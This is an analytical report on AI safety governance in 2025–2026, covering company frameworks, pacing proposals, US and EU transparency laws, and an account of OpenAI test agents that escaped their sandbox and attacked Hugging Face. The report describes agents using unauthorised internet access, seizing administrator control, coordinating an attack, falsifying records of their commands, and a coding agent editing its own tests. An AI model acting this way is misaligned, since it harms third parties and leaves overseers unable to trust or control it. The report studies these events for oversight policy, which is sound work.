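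The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asks outside experts to grade companies on a wider range of conduct. In its December 2025 index, the best grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. No company scored above a D on planning for the risk that people lose control of very capable AI. Despite the institute's position, its ranking broadly matches that of Wang and colleagues. In both, the companies that talk most about safety also do more of it than the rest.

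Promises with dates are easier to judge. xAI, which signed in Seoul, published only a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish within three months. It missed that deadline and published in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google had called the release experimental and said it was honoring its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide whether the promise covered an experimental release to the public.

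### What changed when the frameworks met the market

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since revised their frameworks, and the newer versions are stricter in several ways.

Google DeepMind's revisions to its safety policy matter most for alignment. In 2025 it added provisions for models that might deceive their developers or resist being shut down, and it extended its safety reviews from public releases to some large internal deployments. OpenAI's April 2025 policy requires safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level, "Critical." Anthropic's February 2026 policy introduced regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The company published a redacted risk report in August 2026.

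Other changes weakened the companies' promises. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it would address it through its rules for model behavior and use. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard it was about to need, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal model weights. Eight days later it released the first model under that standard. The narrower standard may have been the realistic one, since very few companies could stop a determined insider with deep access, but a rule constrains a company only weakly if the company can change it just before it applies.

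Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all revised their safety policies to make some commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a warning that it might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's caution alone would do society little good. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided, among other conditions, that it announced the change publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic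 dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its chief scientist told Time that stopping alone while competitors moved ahead would not help anyone.

By April 2025, all three companies had made their restraint depend partly on other developers' restraint, as the two-lab game predicts. Their reasoning may be right, because a careful lab that falls far behind has less influence over what the others build. But these conditional promises are weakest when competition is fiercest, which is also when companies are most tempted to skip checks.

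The best recent evidence in favor of frameworks comes from OpenAI. Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a further reason: early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company's own threshold helped slow training, and no regulator could have ordered the change so quickly. But the pause depended on somebody noticing the problem, and *Who Can Say No?* reports that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the agents in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. The pause was also temporary, and by November the company had a public Astra model.

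### The call to pace the frontier

By then many people in the industry were saying that companies could not solve the problem individually. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing it.

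Amodei (2026), a chief executive, joined their cause on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned systems could do together. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wanted developers to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but he did not want training to stop.

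Amodei had thought a pause pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating. He argued that current models offer plenty to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
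2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting evaluators in. This is consistent with its February revision because, unlike slowing down alone, letting evaluators in does not require a company to fall behind. On the second step, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Antitrust law may therefore discourage the labs in the two-lab game from making the agreement that would rescue them both.

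*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that other AI CEOs responded within hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and said his company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction and said the details needed working out. The article also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know they were seeking rules that favored them.

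The dare is unfair if a company that slows down alone only hands the lead to a rival. It is fairer as a test of the smaller steps a company can take by itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when he issued it. A slowdown tends to suit whoever is in front. Karpf would rather treat the warning as a reason to stop giving people like Amodei so much power.

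The White House accord followed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, The Information reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The publication predicted that the company would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. This is partly because people who endorse pacing can mean different things by it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote in mid-November that nobody knew what pacing would involve or how anyone would enforce it.

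The pledge to admit evaluators is the one part of the September declarations that outsiders can already check. By November Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators. OpenAI had promised the same "employee level" access, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same view, though he thought the four were well chosen and gave the company credit for acting voluntarily. A company that has made several overlapping promises can also choose which one to be judged by. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and left out Altman's stronger promise of two months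 earlier.

Amodei has since asked for legislation. In November he outlined a law with five elements, including mandatory audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following it voluntarily and hoped "to formalize" them over time. He wants the government to bind his competitors, as a lab in the two-lab game should if it really prefers to delay.

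### Chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared for their reputation, and in 1989 their trade association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members pledged to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbors, but for years no outside body checked whether they did.

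*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, between 1987 and 1996. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry association had not expelled any company for failing to comply. The paper concluded that, without explicit penalties, the program had attracted companies that wanted the reputation of membership without making the effort. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program.

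Researchers could discover this only because a 1986 US law required factories to report their toxic releases. AI has no comparable register, so a safety pact among developers could fail in the same way for years without anyone being able to show it.

The nuclear industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and the industry's insurer has considered the grades when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns and other signs of trouble became much rarer during the 1980s, though the government also tightened its own rules in those years, so the improvement was not all due to INPO.

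The title of Joseph Rees's standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' shared risk. A serious accident at any plant could have ended the industry, so each company had a reason to care how the others behaved. But peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for new leadership, and the top executives left. INPO knew in detail how the plant was run, but the owner listened because of the regulator's threat.

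AI developers have some of the same fear of a shared disaster. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But the utilities of the 1980s mostly served separate territories and lost no customers by helping one another, while AI developers compete for the same customers. Auditors under the September accord also have no regulator they can ask to order a developer to stop.

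## What do transparency laws make AI developers disclose?

Since January 2026, California's transparency law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety policies. No such law applied when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, and no outside body could demand a justification, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the EU has a broader one. These laws can affect alignment only through what developers have to write down, who reads it, and what those readers can do about it.

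### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), counting any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each did a million billion operations a second would need almost four months to reach that threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers," those that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up could therefore train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and be exempt from most of the duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

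A large developer has to produce four things:

- A published framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the danger that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight.
- A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
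- A report of any critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovering it, to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months. This goes to the same office, and the developer may specify a different schedule if it is reasonable.

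California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* points out that much of the law codifies what the big companies already claimed to do.

The framework and the risk summaries concern only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Evading control is an alignment failure, so the law covers the worst kinds of misalignment. But it doesn't cover the coding agent that edits its own tests in 4 percent of runs, so the agent's developer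 could leave that figure out of every document SB 53 requires.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Three of its four kinds require actual harm: tampering with or stealing model weights that results in death or injury, losing control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This fourth kind is the closest the law comes to an early warning about alignment, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

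In its first year, SB 53 did not cover the incident that most alarmed the industry, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. A billion dollars of damage is a reasonable definition of a catastrophe, but it is a poor threshold for reporting, because a warning system is most useful when it collects near misses. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it a month after disclosing the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

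### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's law in December 2025, on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier one and copies California's thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and four kinds of incident almost word for word. For the same reasons as California's law, it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

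New York's law differs from California's mostly in timing and administration. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting as soon as it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's wording is better suited to a company that notices odd signals and takes weeks to work out what they mean, as OpenAI did between May and July. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and a developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than quarterly.

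The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must pay for the office and file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they operate a frontier model in the state. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office had opened registration by mid-November. The office can also write regulations, which may be New York's most useful addition. If officials find the first frameworks too vague, they could respond without waiting for the legislature. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections.

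### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model secure. Article 53 adds duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation for officials and publishing a summary of the training data.

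These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary and gives signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Those that sign agree to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a safety framework and a report on each model before its release. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), they must review the framework at least once a year and send the AI Office every update within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

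Every such company has to assess the four risks named in the chapter: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In assessing them, it should consider the model's tendencies, including misalignment with human intent, as well as its capabilities. None of the American laws addresses alignment so directly. The coding agent's developer could still argue that editing tests has nothing to do with losing control of a model, but officials in Brussels could ask about the edits.

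By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably train no models large enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the act and show by other means that they do, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

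### Who gets the information?

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| **Who receives information** | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Mainly the AI Office |
| **What the public sees** | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions | The same | A summary of training data; safety summaries in some cases |
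| **Unreleased models** | Framework and confidential summaries | The same | Some duties before release; unclear for models that stay internal |
| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| **Who may check** | No routine inspection | No routine inspection | The Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

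The American laws make developers disclose more to the public than the European one does, but less to officials. In California, a company must publish its whole framework, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Under the Code, a company must give the AI Office fuller versions of its framework and model reports, but it has to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's government receives little information that the public does not, except about incidents and internal use.

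Developers' internal use of their models probably matters most for alignment, but California's SB 53 doesn't make them disclose it to the public. The law requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available for others to use. The *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's account of the bill, records that an amendment removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosures. Developers send only summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency office, in confidence, and the state's public-records law does not apply to them. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since an assessment might describe exactly how to defeat a company's safeguards, but it means that oversight depends on the office having staff who can tell a serious assessment from a merely reassuring one. The law also requires summaries only of "any assessment" a developer makes,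 so a developer that does few assessments has little to report.

The EU AI Act is unclear about whether its duties cover models that a company uses only internally. It excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. One sentence of its preamble exempts models used only for a company's internal processes, but under the next, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If a company kept its best model for internal use, the company and the Commission could each cite the preamble in support of its position.

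Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about whether it gives the state a way to check what companies say. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies verify their claims. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify anything, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right about the text of the law. The emergency office must review the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to visit a company, question its staff or test a model. Ziosi's account better describes what California could build, and it lists a stronger evaluation system among the things the state still needs.

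### Rules that companies write and the law enforces

In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation". Each company would write rules to suit its own business, and a regulator would approve them or send them back if they were too weak. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence. The company's own inspectors would do most of the checking, and the government would mainly check the inspectors.

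SB 53 and the RAISE Act adopt most of Braithwaite's model, but they don't require an official to approve a company's framework beforehand. The company writes and publishes the framework itself and must follow it. The EU is closer to Braithwaite's model because the AI Office receives the frameworks and the Commission can demand stronger measures if it finds a framework inadequate.

Even without approval, the law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. Suppose the developer of the cheating agent had voluntarily included its 1 percent limit in its SB 53 framework. If the chief executive had then overruled the safety committee and shipped the agent at 4 percent, the company would have broken the law. Telling the public that it had followed its framework would have been a second violation, unless the company reasonably believed this. Under a voluntary policy, the same decision would at most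 have embarrassed the company. The law also gives the committee a better argument, since the possibility of a lawsuit by the attorney general may persuade an executive who no longer listens to safety concerns.

But the company has at least three ways out. It could have written from the start that agents must not tamper with tests "unacceptably often," a rule no court could easily apply. Or it could raise the limit to 5 percent just before the launch. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so customers might have the agent before anyone outside the company learned of the change. No official can reject the reason. Finally, the company could break the rule and pay the fine. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law counts as large. A court could find several violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety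 Frameworks* (2025) points out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. In the game between two labs with one launch date, a penalty this small would change neither lab's choice, though a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover might.

A company that promises a lot also takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Before SB 53, a company faced no penalty for failing to meet a precise and demanding framework. Now it can be sued over every exact number, so a careful lawyer would advise taking the numbers out. SB 53 counters this incentive only slightly, by requiring companies to describe their thresholds. New York's demand for detail counters it more strongly, if the state's officials use it.

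### What companies published in 2026

The best evidence on how companies revise their policies comes from Zhu, who collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act, or how binding the commitment was. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision was enough to tell a reader about the change and its direction.

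When companies published an account of how they had revised their commitments, they failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes, or 30 percent if mentioning the general kind of commitment that had changed counts as identifying the change. Across all revisions, including those with no published account, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left out 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them.

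Google DeepMind removed the numbers from one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The old wording gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a substantial speed-up, while the new wording compares progress only with "historical rates." Its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened." OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but now does so at its own discretion. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. Both companies made these changes before SB 53 took effect, so they aren't evidence that lawyers were responding to the law, but they do show how easily a checkable promise turns into one that nobody can enforce.

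Zhu's comparison of revisions before and after January 2026 comes closest so far to testing whether SB 53 changed anything. Companies' accounts left out 60 percent of material changes in the three earlier revisions and 67 percent in the five later ones. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78 percent to 72 percent. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused, and Zhu makes no causal claim. Language models also did much of the coding, under one researcher's direction, and they often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Still, there is no sign of a large improvement. xAI's June 2026 revision made 44 material changes, and Zhu found no account of it. If xAI counts as a large frontier developer, which seems likely, this does not appear to meet the duty to publish a justification.

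The law requires a company to explain why its framework changed, but not to list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing all the edits would meet this requirement, though readers would still have to work out which edits mattered. Anthropic already publishes such copies for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, and its account of that revision omitted 58 of 86 material changes. The amendment would take little effort, and officials could enforce it without understanding alignment.

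Some companies now keep two sets of rules. OpenAI has its older Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote to meet legal requirements. In the newer document, OpenAI promises to place each model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, the same four that the EU's Code names. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by releasing two versions of GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published evaluations under its older framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

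OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that the newer framework shows how its practices align with legal requirements. This position seems hard to reconcile with the text of the law. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the newer framework, SB 53 required it to summarize the result, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its own rule. OpenAI might answer that its existing evaluations cover the same ground under other names, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough. The maximum penalty for three violations is $3 million.

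The complaint also shows some benefits of the law. OpenAI had to address loss of control in a binding document that the public could read, and a small nonprofit could compare that document with what the company released, without needing an inspector. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune in effect that companies have to follow through once they've set the rules, though he also stressed that they are free to choose what the rules are.

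Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from its website, so nobody could check the changelog against them. Anthropic had moved some of its promises about security audits from its main policy into this framework, but did not mention the move in its account of the revision. The move may have strengthened those promises, because a Californian court can enforce a compliance framework more easily than a policy the company describes as voluntary.

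Companies have disclosed even less about their training data, which a separate California law, AB 2013, has required them to describe since January. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted disclosures, but that much of the content was vague. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. In it, Google acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted material, which readers could already have assumed. Companies can evidently meet the law's deadline while disclosing very little.

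No analysis so far appears to show that any of these laws changed how a company trains or tests a model. It is early, and the most important effects might be invisible, such as an executive deciding against a risky release because of what the company would have to admit in its report.

### What happened when factories had to report their pollution

Other industries have had disclosure laws for decades. The best known case is the US Toxics Release Inventory, the register that exposed the poor record of the chemical industry's voluntary program. The 1986 law that created it required factories that used more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals to report each year how many pounds they released into the air, water and ground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures for each factory. The law set no limit on releases.

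The first national figures came out in 1989 and were much larger than most people expected. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Some companies acted before publication. In 1988 Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90 percent within about four years. By the end of the 1990s, factories' reported releases of the original chemicals were nearly half those of 1988.

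It is hard to know how much of that fall the register caused, though many people credit it. There are no comparable figures from before the law, and researchers can't compare the factories that reported with similar ones that didn't, because all factories above the thresholds in the covered industries had to start reporting at once. Other things were also reducing pollution. Congress tightened the rules on toxic air pollutants in 1990, the EPA began a voluntary reduction program in 1991, and an international treaty was phasing out several of the listed solvents because they damaged the ozone layer.

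Part of the reported fall may also not reflect a real drop in pollution. Factories mostly estimated their releases, and they could change their method. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that government air monitors did not always record the large reductions that companies reported. Factories that drop below the reporting threshold also leave the register, even if they still pollute. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, calculated that such factories could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts.

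The effects of disclosure are easier to measure where a law treated similar organisations differently. Since 1998, American water suppliers above a certain size have had to mail their customers an annual report on water quality, including any violations, while smaller suppliers could publish it less directly. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compared the two groups in Massachusetts and found that mailing the reports cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 percent. The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades, another popular example, is weaker. An influential study credited the grades that Los Angeles put in restaurant windows with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same apparent effect in nearby counties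 that had not changed their grading. The likelier cause was a large salmonella outbreak that had pushed up the earlier figures.

So disclosure can change what companies do, at least when readers can compare the results and recognize a bad one. An investor in 1989 could rank chemical companies by pounds released without knowing any chemistry. Disclosures under the AI laws are mostly prose in which each company describes its own tests against its own thresholds, so two honest reports may contain no comparable figures. The threshold problem could also recur if capable models need less computing power and fall below 10^26 operations, as the Massachusetts factories dropped off the register. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, starting by January 2027.

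Lawmakers could ask for a measure closer to pounds of pollution, such as how often each company's agents cheat on a common set of tasks. Publishing this rate would probably embarrass the worst companies into trying to lower it. However, a developer could lower the rate by training its agent on those tasks without making the agent any more honest. Monsanto's engineers, by contrast, knew how to capture a solvent before it escaped, which made the air outside the plant cleaner.

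## What have regulators been able to do to the leading AI companies so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to look for the answers to their test. California has since sued OpenAI, and in August the European Commission gained the power to fine developers and order them to change their models. By early December, neither California nor the Commission was publicly known to have made a company change a model. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published dates for the break-in, which makes it an unusually good case for judging how soon a regulator could have stepped in.

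### Who knew about the break-in, and when

The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that the hacking lasted from 9 to 13 July, based on Hugging Face's analysis. California says it lasted roughly two and a half days, apparently because the state counts only the attack on Hugging Face's own systems, which OpenAI dates to 11 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up without permission, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

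OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, together with Hugging Face's announcement, gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal system; the on-call team lets the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken administrator control of that system, and they shut it down |
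| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system broke in, without saying whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A third alert starts an investigation, and OpenAI realises that its own agents were probably responsible |
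| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

On 17 July, OpenAI still thought it might be one of the victims. Its staff had seen many warning signs by then, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant. The company now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

If a law had required OpenAI to report what its staff found on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have made the report due on 8 July, the day the agents in this attack reached the public internet. California's 15-day deadline would have made it due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An official who received the earlier report would still have needed the power to stop the tests, and would have had to understand the report faster than OpenAI's staff understood what they had found.

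OpenAI had no duty to tell the public that its software had hacked Hugging Face. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California requires companies to disclose when hackers have breached their data. That duty falls on victims such as Hugging Face.

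Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

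OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, so it would have been harder to argue that the whole incident was internal research and outside the EU's rules. But the Commission could not yet punish anyone for failing to report, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

### Six days inside OpenAI

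The first outsiders to examine the agents' records in detail came at OpenAI's invitation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI gave them two days, from 29 to 31 July, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions from their first draft. After they noted gaps in their second draft, OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August to look at a fuller set of transcripts.

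The investigators had seven questions to answer and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. Mission Local reported that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. They also could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report points out.

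Even on those terms, they found things that no law in force would have revealed. According to Redwood Research, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, so that it showed a different command from the one they ran. All of this was on a small scale, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to oversee agents by reading their records, including a regulator.

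The terms excluded the questions a prosecutor would ask first. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the researchers' work but told Mission Local that it hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation. OpenAI's own technical report covers some of this, including the decision on 27 June to let the test run, but OpenAI chose what to include.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

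State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, moved first. In a letter dated 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, Iowa and its partners asked the company to keep all relevant records, protect whistleblowers, and stop evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control. The letter was not a court order, and its most concrete threat was that a court could penalise OpenAI for destroying evidence. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

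California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The state was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, on 16 November.

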